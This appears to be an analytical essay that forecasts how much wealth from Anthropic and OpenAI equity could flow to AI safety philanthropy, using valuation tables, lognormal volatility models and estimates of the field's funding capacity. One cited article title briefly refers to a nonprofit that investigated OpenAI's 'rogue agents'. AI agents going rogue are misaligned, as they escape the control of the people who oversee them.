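|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $850 billion × 26% | 220 | 276 |
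| Anthropic's founders | $900 billion × 13% × 80% | 90 | 118 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | Scaled up from an older estimate | 60 | 70 |
| **Total assets** | | **370** | **464** |
| **Yearly giving at 10%** | | **37** | **46** |

The employee figure is the roughest. Ransohoff started from an estimate of $20–40 billion at a $350 billion valuation. Scaling that range to $900 billion gives $51–103 billion, and she chose $60 billion to be conservative. She also assumed the founders owned 13% of Anthropic, within a range of 12–18%. The company's filing later showed about 10%, but the share price has since risen more than enough to offset the error. The November total leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which would raise it to $538 billion.

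Her upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors pay out 15%. The exact product is $111 billion.

Ransohoff calls the result "intended" spending, meaning what donors would like to give each year if they found enough good projects. The figure covers every cause, from malaria to scientific research, and the calculation doesn't estimate how much would go to AI safety.

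The 10% payout rate is defensible if funders pay out at average rates. Applying average rates of 5–9% to the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion and 20–25% to the other $150 billion gives an overall rate of 11–15%. But the foundation plans to pay out a far smaller share of its assets than the average foundation does. If it spends $1 billion a year instead of $22 billion, the May estimate falls from $37 billion to $16 billion, with the Anthropic figures unchanged.

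### How wide the range should be

In Asterisk, Berger called a 10% payout "not a crazy assumption" and put the assets at perhaps $400 billion. But he objected to the precision of a single figure of $40 billion a year, because he thought the range of outcomes was much wider. Both inputs depend on the value of two volatile companies, and nobody has seen a surge of this size before, so the early years are especially hard to predict.

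Press reports have since quoted $40 billion as Berger's own forecast. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes that forecast as essentially Ransohoff's model restated by the organisation that expects to benefit most, so the two figures count as a single piece of evidence.

Reich thought the estimate could be radically wrong in either direction. His case for a lower figure is that wealthy people have historically given 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. That rate describes private fortunes, so it fits the founders, who still own their shares, better than a foundation. Applying it to the $150 billion that Ransohoff assigns to founders and employees gives $1.5–2.3 billion a year. Adding $1 billion from the OpenAI Foundation brings the total to roughly $3 billion, less than a tenth of her lower figure. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of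 Philanthropy* (2026) also predicts that the new money will change less than its enthusiasts think.

He argues for a higher figure based on what these donors believe. Someone who expects AI to make the world vastly richer within ten years has little reason to save for later, since fewer causes would then need philanthropy. Spending a fund evenly over ten years means paying out 10% of the original amount each year, before investment returns. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion. According to the paper, earlier recommendations to spend just over 1% a year could perform up to 40% worse than the best schedule, because they were made without modeling how soon powerful AI might arrive.

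Past donors' behavior supports the low figure, while the current donors' stated beliefs support the high one. The past donors mostly felt no deadline, so their behavior is weaker evidence here than usual. But even donors who want to spend quickly have to find time to decide where the money should go, and most of these donors have demanding jobs.

### Chuzeville's model for AI safety

Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) estimates how much of the $370 billion could reach AI safety under a strict definition. Its model starts with assets, then adjusts for liquidity (how much the owner can turn into cash), payout and cause share. It then compares the result with what the field could use responsibly. The base case, in billions of dollars, is as follows.

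| Year | Funding available | Funding the field could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2027 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 |
| 2033 | 6.84 | At least 6.84 |
| 2035 | 6.84 | 14.86 |

The table treats all funding in 2025 and 2027 as usable. In the model, both groups of donors can sell starting in 2028, so funding jumps almost seventeenfold that year and then stays roughly flat. The field's capacity grows more slowly, so about $20 billion accumulates unused from 2028 to 2032. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario to criticise, not a forecast.

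The assumptions about liquidity, payout and cause share matter as a product, and the published results show what that product is:

| Pool | Assets | Yearly AI safety funding | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $78.3 billion | $3.68 billion | 4.7% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $221.5 billion | $3.17 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's employees | $10.9 billion | None | 0% |

The OpenAI Foundation's pool is 2.8 times as large as the founders', but the founders' pool yields more because its combined rate is 3.3 times as high. The founders' rate of 4.7% is high. If they could sell everything and paid out 10% a year, nearly half of their giving would have to go to AI safety. At a 20% payout, the share would still be 24%. For the OpenAI Foundation, a rate of 1.4% could mean a 5% payout with 29% going to AI safety. That is $3.17 billion for AI safety alone, about three times the minimum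 the foundation planned to spend on everything in its first year of large-scale giving.

Each percentage point of founder ownership changes the result by $326 million a year. Dividing $3.68 billion by $326 million puts the founders' stake in the model at about 11.3% of Anthropic. Each point is therefore worth $78.3 billion ÷ 11.3, or about $6.9 billion of pledged shares, and 4.7% of that is $326 million. This is about one and a half times the model's figure for the entire field in 2025, so a small error in the founders' stake, which nobody outside Anthropic knew in July, could exceed all existing funding.

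The model's oddest choice is to leave employees out of the yearly result, since most of them can give sooner than the founders. Its 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion is also low. Manifund's table lists $409 million in AI safety grants that year from Coefficient Giving alone, nearly twice the model's total for the field. A strict definition may explain the difference, but the baseline also determines the model's estimate of capacity, which is 4.2 times the baseline, or $0.92 billion.

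Another model gives a lower starting point for the new money. David Reinstein's *Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA* (2026) estimates that a median of $0.83 billion in AI wealth will have gone to AI safety and effective altruism by the end of 2027, with an 80% interval of $0.16–3.0 billion. AI tools generated most of the model, and the interval reflects its chosen inputs, not a record of past forecasts. The median is a cumulative total for a broader set of causes, so it does not conflict with Chuzeville's $0.41 billion for 2027. One critic thought even these inputs were too optimistic and expected grants to come three to nine months after the lockup ends.

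### What the November listing changed

The listing has replaced several of Chuzeville's inputs with better numbers.

| Input | July model | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of Anthropic | About 11.3% | About 9% |
| Value of the founders' pledge | $78.3 billion | $118 billion |
| Employee pledges and match | $10.9 billion | $70 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Not included | $74 billion |
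| When Anthropic's donors can sell | 2028 | Most staff by May 2027, founders by November 2027 |

The model's estimate of the founders' pool was nearly right when the model came out, although it assumed too large a stake. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at nearly $80 billion at the last private price, almost the same as the model's total. If the model applied the 80% pledge to the whole stake, it must have used a valuation of about $870 billion, below the $965 billion of Anthropic's latest funding round, and the two errors cancelled out.

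If the model's combined rates stay the same and only the asset values are replaced, the estimate is $5.5 billion a year from the founders and, at OpenAI's November valuation, $3.9 billion from its foundation. The total rises from $6.84 billion to about $9.5 billion. Each percentage point of founder ownership would now be worth about $600 million a year, but ownership is no longer an important source of error because the filing gives the number of shares.

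The jump in 2028 is still a reasonable assumption for the founders, because their lockup is longer, but it comes too late for employees. The listing doesn't directly affect the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares still have no public market.

### Evidence on cause share

The founders have named no recipients for their pledges, and their public statements suggest several possible causes. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder, have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, which can include those working on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Fortune (2026) discusses the founders' 80% pledge alongside Amodei's warnings about extreme concentrations of wealth, which would suggest giving to reduce poverty or inequality. The expected gift to Trump Accounts is unrelated to AI safety.

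Shortly after Anthropic's May funding round, someone guessed online that 17% of the founders' wealth would go to good AI safety work and that staff would donate 14% of theirs well. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, so 17% is about a fifth of their pledge. The person assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their shares, so 14% is also about a fifth of what staff pledged. The person called these quick guesses and advised others not to rely on them.

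Anthropic's staff are more varied than their reputation suggests. Nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice the total from four rival AI developers, but a very small share of Anthropic's workforce. Staff who follow the movement's advice may well give to GiveWell, which recommends charities that prevent malaria and other diseases. Some give to political campaigns instead. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to candidates and other political work on AI safety, more than their income that year. Campaign gifts don't come from charitable accounts, so they reduce what is left for grants.

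Grant records are better evidence than statements, although none yet covers these donors. Coefficient Giving is probably the closest comparison, since its main funders were early Anthropic investors with an interest in AI risk. Berger said that in 2025 it operated at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's scale, which Ransohoff puts at about $9 billion a year. This implies that Coefficient gave about $900 million, of which the $409 million for AI safety was about 45%. The share may be lower in 2026. TNW reports that Coefficient expects to give $2 billion, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half has to cover AI safety, animal welfare, scientific research and several other causes.

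Anthropic's corporate giving suggests that a much lower share of the Public Benefit Fund would go to AI safety. The company has committed $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers in nonprofits, according to Canelakes. It has also announced $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. None of this $600 million is mainly for reducing catastrophic risk. The closest commitment to that goal is $40 million this year for Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. Counting it as AI safety spending gives a share of about 6%, but it is political spending, which Anthropic has ruled out for the fund's stock.

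The OpenAI Foundation's priorities also suggest that only a small share of its money will go to AI safety. Besides its grants to community groups, it has committed $60 million over three years to AI forecasting for small farmers in Asia and East Africa. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. Its programme on AI resilience could pay for a good deal of safety work, depending on how the foundation interprets "AI resilience".

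Other causes are already preparing to ask for the money. Africa Jobs Fund writes in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* that a tenth of the money, about $5 billion a year, could plausibly go to Sub-Saharan Africa. The Associated Press reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to grow quickly, and that the head of Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Each of these groups has a stronger record of spending large sums, or a simpler way to do so, than most AI safety organisations.

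Some AI safety groups will refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses personal donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

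When groups refuse money from Anthropic's employees, this probably affects who funds each group more than how much the field receives. If the employees paid for technical research that Coefficient Giving now supports, Coefficient could spend more on groups that refuse the employees' money. This works less well for groups that also want to avoid indirect influence, because Coefficient's main funders moved an Anthropic stake of their own into a nonprofit.

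Donors' views could also leave some kinds of work unfunded. Transformer considers PauseAI and MIRI unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock, because those groups want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. Critics expect the money to favour research that AI companies would have done anyway. Such research counts towards an estimate of total spending, but may add little to an estimate of how much extra safety work the donations bring about.

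### How much the field can use

A grantmaker needs people to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving has about 180 staff. If the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities takes up little of their time, each handles about $5.6 million of other grants a year. The Gates Foundation has one or two thousand employees for about $9 billion a year, or $4.5–9 million each. At these rates, granting Chuzeville's $6.84 billion a year would take roughly 750 to 1,500 people. They would need to understand AI safety, and the organisations they would fund want to hire the same people.

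Recipients are scarce as well. Coefficient granted Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, a large award by the field's standards. Spending $6.84 billion a year would take 187 awards of that size annually. The blog The Counterfactual argues that expanding today's fellowships and research groups will not be enough and that donors will need new kinds of projects.

Reich said that wealthy donors want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes, and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually have only two of the three. He recommended giving through organisations like Coefficient, which already employ experts. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow such organisations' advice, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions.

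A donor could get around the shortage of people by offering large prizes for specific results and letting anyone compete, which requires less judgment in advance. Another proposal is to buy computing power for AI systems that do safety research. Its supporters think this could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars, though hardly anyone has tested the idea. Whether capacity is closer to $1 billion or $10 billion a year depends largely on whether this approach works. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a limit based only on the number of human researchers may soon be out of date.

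Chuzeville's capacity figures require average growth of about 49% a year from 2028 to 2035. The field has grown quickly before, but from a much smaller base. If growth were 25% a year instead, capacity would reach only $2.8 billion in 2033, and most of the available money would remain unspent.

### Three cases from one share price

Each case below estimates the AI safety grants that Anthropic's four groups of charitable shares would fund in 2028. All the cases value these shares at $87.64 each, or $262 billion in total. The central case uses the earlier illustrative figure of $45 billion, or 17% of the total, for shares transferred by the end of 2027.

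| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $262 billion | $262 billion | $262 billion |
| Fraction transferred by the start of 2028 | 5% | 17% | 40% |
| Sale discount | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Payout rate | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Cause share | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| **AI safety grants in 2028** | **$26 million** | **$820 million** | **$11.4 billion** |
| Field's capacity for new money | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
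| **Amount the field could use** | **$26 million** | **$820 million** | **$5 billion** |

In the low case, employees are slow to transfer shares, rarely use the DAFs they open, and give mostly to other causes. In the high case, employees and some founders act on a belief that time is short. The high case assumes that the share of giving that goes to AI safety equals Coefficient Giving's in 2025. The share could be higher, since Tallinn's giving in 2023 was probably closer to two thirds AI safety.

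Like Chuzeville's model, the capacity figures assume that the field could spend 4.2 times its 2025 funding in 2028. They then subtract the 2025 funding. For that funding, the low figure uses the model's baseline of $0.22 billion, and the central figure uses the $469 million that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy granted to AI safety that year. The high figure of $5 billion is a guess that assumes heavy spending on computing power. Even in the high case, recipients would leave more than half of the 2028 grants unspent, or donors would hold the money back.

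The central case is far below Chuzeville's $3.68 billion from the founders alone, mainly because it assumes that the founders will have transferred only 5% of their pledged shares by 2028. If $143 billion of shares eventually reached charities, as in the cautious estimate above, the central rates would give $2.6 billion a year, before allowing for share growth or money already spent.

The OpenAI Foundation would add to each case. If it spends $1 billion a year and a tenth goes to AI safety, it contributes $100 million. If it becomes a private foundation and pays out 5% of its current stake a year, a tenth of that is $1.4 billion, more than all the Anthropic money in the central case.

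Changing one factor at a time in the central case, before any limit on capacity, shows which ones matter most.

| Factor | Grants at its low value | Grants at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause share | $205 million | $1.84 billion | 9 |
| Fraction transferred | $241 million | $1.93 billion | 8 |
| Payout rate | $410 million | $2.05 billion | 5 |
| Sale discount | $713 million | $864 million | 1.2 |

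Cause share and the fraction transferred are too close in importance to rank confidently, because the ranges are judgments. The sale discount clearly matters least. It can determine the value of a gift of meme coins, but for shares in a company this large, even a 20% loss is small compared with the effect of the other factors.

Unlike the other factors, capacity has no effect until grants reach it. A capacity of $0.7 billion would reduce the central case by about 15%. A capacity of $1.5 billion would not change the central case, but it would limit the top of each of the first three ranges, so a higher cause share, faster transfers and a higher payout rate would all lead to the same $1.5 billion of work in 2028.

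## How volatility and correlation widen the forecasts

The $262 billion value of Anthropic's charitable shares uses the closing price on 23 November. The shares fell 13% the next day to below $76, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). An analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, but the price recovered within a week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 that week and a close of $106.45 on 30 November. The same 3 billion shares were worth $221 billion at the low and $319 billion at that close.

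Donors will make most of their grants years from now, and nobody knows what the pledged assets will be worth then. A forecast therefore needs a model of how far their prices could move.

### The lognormal model

The standard model treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk. After T years,

price = starting price × exp((g − σ²/2) · T + σ · √T · Z)

where g is the expected yearly growth rate, σ is the yearly volatility and Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The resulting prices follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Its mean is higher than its median, the value that the price has an even chance of exceeding:

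median = mean × exp(−σ²T/2)

Suppose a $100 share either doubles or halves each year with equal probability. After two years it is worth $400 a quarter of the time, $100 half the time and $25 a quarter of the time. The mean is $156, but the median is still $100, because the $400 outcome pulls up the average.

A yearly volatility of 60% is plausible for a young technology company. Over three years, σ²T/2 is 0.54, so the median is about 58% of the mean. The 95th percentile is exp(1.645 × 0.6 × √3) ≈ 5.5 times the median, and the 5th percentile is the median divided by the same factor.

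| Yearly volatility | Years | Median as a share of the mean | Factor from the median to the 5th or 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 79% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 1 | 84% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 58% | 5.5 |
| 60% | 5 | 41% | 9.1 |
| 100% | 3 | 22% | 17 |

If Anthropic's expected growth were zero, the mean value of the $262 billion in charitable shares would still be $262 billion in three years, but the median would be $153 billion. The 90% range would run from $28 billion to $844 billion. A charity that budgeted for its part of the mean would have about a 70% chance of receiving less.

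The central scenario of $820 million in AI safety grants in 2028 assumes a constant share price. If charitable accounts kept their shares until the middle of that year, uncertainty about the price alone would give the scenario a 90% range of about $180 million to $2.1 billion.

### Jumps and company failure

Large price jumps happen more often than the model predicts. At 60% yearly volatility, a typical daily move is 3.8%, and the model would produce a one-day rise of 16% about once in 80 years. Anthropic's shares rose that much on 30 November, less than two weeks after listing. This suggests that the model understates the chance of extreme outcomes, though it doesn't prove that 60% is too low for the long run, because trading is often volatile just after a listing.

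Company failure is a bigger problem, because a lognormal price never reaches zero. A 2% chance of failure each year adds up to about 6% over three years, enough to lower the 5th percentile from $28 billion to zero. AiSeek reports that Anthropic had about $900 billion of future spending commitments in September, compared with $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. The company expected to spend about $70 billion over the coming year, less than the $117 billion it raised around the listing, so failure within a year looks unlikely. After that, its survival depends on continued growth or more money from investors.

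### Stakes that move together

Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake to Anthropic's charitable shares roughly doubles the total but does little to make it more predictable, because news about AI demand, computing costs or new regulation affects both companies.

Correlation measures how closely two returns move together. It is 1 when they move in lockstep and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For a fund with half its money in each of two assets of equal volatility σ and correlation ρ,

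fund volatility = σ · √((1 + ρ)/2)

The formula assumes the fund trades regularly to keep the halves equal. The table shows a fund with a mean value of $100 billion after three years, made up of assets with 60% volatility.

| Fund | Fund volatility | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One asset | 60% | $11 billion | $58 billion | $322 billion |
| Two assets, correlation 0.8 | 57% | $12 billion | $62 billion | $311 billion |
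| Two assets, correlation 0 | 42% | $23 billion | $76 billion | $256 billion |

A second, independent asset doubles the value in a bad outcome. With a correlation of 0.8, the improvement is barely noticeable.

Anthropic's charitable shares and the OpenAI Foundation's $276 billion stake are nearly equal in value, so the same percentages apply to their total of $538 billion. With no expected growth, the 90% range after three years is $65 billion to $1.7 trillion at a correlation of 0.8, and $123 billion to $1.4 trillion at a correlation of 0. The true ranges would be somewhat wider because the owners won't trade to keep the two stakes equal.

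The correlation is hard to estimate. OpenAI's shares have no public price, and Anthropic had produced only six daily returns by the end of November, too few to statistically distinguish a measured correlation of less than about 0.8 from zero. Indirect evidence suggests the correlation is positive. Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a widely used proxy for AI investments in general. Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) reports that on 24 November, when Anthropic was down 9% in early trading, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8%. But Anthropic and OpenAI also compete, and a large customer that switches from one to the other tends to raise one share price and lower the other.

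Investors also expect shares to move together more when markets fall. Saxo (2026), a broker, reports that an index of the correlation implied by option prices rose 38.5% during a sell-off in June 2026. But it rose only from about 9 to 12, on a scale where 100 means that shares move in perfect step, so this is weak support for a correlation as high as 0.8. However, the index covers large companies from many industries, and two AI developers should have more in common.

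Some donors, such as Tallinn, hold cryptocurrency as well as AI shares. Bitcoin, ether and older AI-related companies such as Nvidia have years of daily prices, so an analyst can measure how their returns correlate, preferably over several periods that include a crash. Until that is done, the rows for correlations of 0 and 0.8 give reasonable limits. The 0.8 row matters most for planning, because a donor whose tokens and shares fall together can't sell either at a good price.

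Correlation also affects the other factors in the conversion formula. When the share price is high, Anthropic's board may add more shares to the Public Benefit Fund, and donors who see rapid AI progress may give faster. When the share price is low, donors may postpone their gifts, and large sales may lose more to price impact. Suppose two factors each have a 90% range that extends a factor of 3.7 either side of the median. The range of their product extends a factor of 6.4 either side if they are independent, and 9.8 if their correlation is 0.5. A simulation that draws positively correlated factors independently will therefore produce too narrow a range.

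### What uncertain money can buy

A volatile fund can do less good than its average value suggests, because funders usually pay for the best projects first. In a common model of this, the good done grows with the logarithm of total spending, so each doubling does the same amount of good, whether from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $10 billion to $20 billion.

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that would do as much good as the uncertain one does on average. Suppose a field has an even chance of receiving $1 billion or $9 billion. The mean is $5 billion, but with logarithmic returns the certainty equivalent is √(1 × 9), or $3 billion, because going from $1 billion to $3 billion does as much good as going from $3 billion to $9 billion.

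For a lognormal fund with logarithmic returns, the certainty equivalent is the median, so the $262 billion of shares would be worth a guaranteed $153 billion in three years. The certainty equivalent is 58% of the mean for one asset. For the two-asset fund, it is 62% at a correlation of 0.8 and 76% at a correlation of 0. Splitting the money between independent assets would therefore raise the certainty equivalent by about 31%, while splitting it between two closely related AI companies would raise it by only about 6%.

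These figures depend on what other money the field has. If the field in the first example already had a secure $4 billion, the gamble would be worth a guaranteed $4.1 billion instead of $3 billion. The figures also depend on the assumption that the value of money to the field grows with its logarithm. Volatility matters less if large sums can buy computing power for safety research at a steady rate of return, because the value of each extra billion then falls more slowly. It matters more if the field can't use more than a fixed amount each year, because money above that limit is useless until later.

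### The argument for diversifying

In 2026 some longtermist donors and advisers, who give priority to humanity's long-term future, argued online that people who share their goals hold far too much Anthropic stock. By one rough estimate, it made up most of their combined wealth. An extra dollar will do more good if Anthropic does badly and these donors are short of money than if it does well and they have plenty. They should therefore prefer investments that pay off when Anthropic fails.

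One adviser who made this argument thought a different reason was about five times as important, although some collaborators disagreed. That reason was that donors could get better returns for the same risk by using leverage, or borrowed money, to buy other investments. Suppose an index fund has 20% volatility and an expected return 6 percentage points above the cost of borrowing. Borrowing enough to triple the position raises the volatility to 60% and the expected return to 18 points above that cost. Anthropic's shares would need an expected return more than 18 points above the cost of borrowing to justify the same risk. Another commenter guessed, before the listing, that Anthropic was three to five times as risky as a broad index fund.

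In practice, leverage has been dangerous. Supporters of the argument had suggested Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that makes leveraged bets on AI companies. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when banks demanded more collateral and it had to sell many of its shares. Even after the 65% loss, the fund was up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies that it had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. A donor's result therefore depended almost entirely on when they invested. Anthropic had been the fund's largest private investment, so a donor who moved money into the fund would have kept some of the risk they wanted to avoid.

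How much Anthropic stock to keep depends mainly on how fast one expects it to grow. If a donor keeps a fraction w of a fund in Anthropic and the rest in safe bonds, logarithmic returns make the best fraction

w = e / σ²

where e is Anthropic's expected yearly return above that of the bonds. At 60% volatility, σ² is 0.36. A donor should keep everything in Anthropic only if they expect it to beat bonds by at least 36 percentage points a year, and should keep half if they expect 18 points.

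Some donors expect that much. One adviser predicted growth of about 80% a year while Anthropic was still private, which would justify selling nothing. Analysts' targets are an unstable guide. The investment bank Canaccord set a target of $135, 78% above the price of $76 on 24 November but only 27% above the close on 30 November. Someone who expected the shares to reach the target in a year would have kept everything on the first date and sold some on the second.

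The votes attached to shares give founders and employees little further reason not to sell, because the founders' control rests on their Class F share and employees have little voting power to lose.

The effect on investor confidence is more serious. If the founders sold most of their shares, investors might suspect the founders had lost faith in the company. The share price could then fall by more than the roughly 8% estimated for selling a tenth of the company, which would reduce the value of everyone else's pledges and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Some of this harm is unavoidable because donors have to sell eventually to pay for grants, but selling gradually on a published schedule would give investors less reason to read each sale as bad news.

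Before the listing, employees' contracts were the main practical obstacle, because they limited sales and barred borrowing against the shares. Manifold Markets' 2025 *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around this. An employee who wants to fund charities immediately would direct another donor's cash, and that donor would later direct a gift of the employee's Anthropic shares. The employee could give before good opportunities disappear and before their values change, and the other donor would gain if the shares rose. Such a trade requires a lot of trust, because the employee's promise may be unenforceable and the two may disagree about what is worth funding.

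### Giving before Anthropic's donors

Expected gifts can change other donors' plans long before the money arrives. In December 2025, Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors whose priorities are similar to those of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. He usually gives half of his income and was considering using savings to give more that year.

In Kaufman's example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give all of it now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 raises the charity's budget by about 9% if given this year, but by 1% if given next year. Kaufman also thought early money could help charities prepare to use larger sums, since programmes take time to grow.

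With logarithmic returns, the second $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next year. The argument also works if the large gifts are far from certain. If the charity would get another $1 million next year without the Anthropic money, giving everything now is still better as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. In the discussion of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, one sceptic gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public and a 30% chance that it would do so by the end of 2028. Even that forecast supports giving early, if going public would lead to gifts on this scale.

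Other commenters doubted that the gain would be so large. The biggest funders could also predict the new money and make their grants earlier, leaving a smaller gap for individual donors to fill. Kaufman also acknowledged that Anthropic's staff might support different causes. Someone who funds campaigns to pause AI development, for example, has less reason to expect their help.

The same forecast can be dangerous for people who plan to receive the money. An early donor loses little if the large gifts never come, but a charity that hired staff in anticipation of them may have to close. A commenter noted that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail, and argued that, even setting the fraud aside, effective altruists had relied far too much on FTX's money. During FTX's boom, people left jobs to start AI safety groups and, after it collapsed, had to compete for much less funding.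 In early 2026 an Anthropic employee warned others not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions on the assumption that the company would go public.

Anthropic listed its shares months before June 2027, the median date on a prediction market when Kaufman wrote. The warning now applies to later steps, such as the founders' transfers and the Public Benefit Fund's first grants. Clawbacks are a smaller danger than they were with FTX. Transformer reports Kaufman's view that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

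### What a forecaster should publish

A forecast should report what donors own separately from its market price. The number of shares changes slowly but the price changes every day, so publishing both with their dates lets readers update the total.

A forecast should include a distribution for the price itself. The next table gives one for the value of Anthropic's charitable shares in late November 2029, assuming a starting price of $87.64, zero expected growth, 60% volatility and a 2% chance each year that the company fails.

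| Chance that the value is lower | Value |
|---|---|
| 10% | $27 billion |
| 25% | $68 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion |
| 75% | $311 billion |
| 90% | $593 billion |

The mean is still $262 billion. Someone who expects 10% growth a year can multiply every figure by 1.33. These values don't account for whether donors will transfer the shares, so the forecaster should estimate the probability of transfer separately for each group of donors and say how it would change after a crash. Simulating price, transfer, payout and the share going to AI safety together would then produce a range of AI safety grants for each year.

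Different readers need different parts of that range. A charity deciding how many permanent staff to hire should look at a low percentile of next year's grants. A donor deciding whether to give early needs to know how likely a large increase in funding is and when it would probably come.
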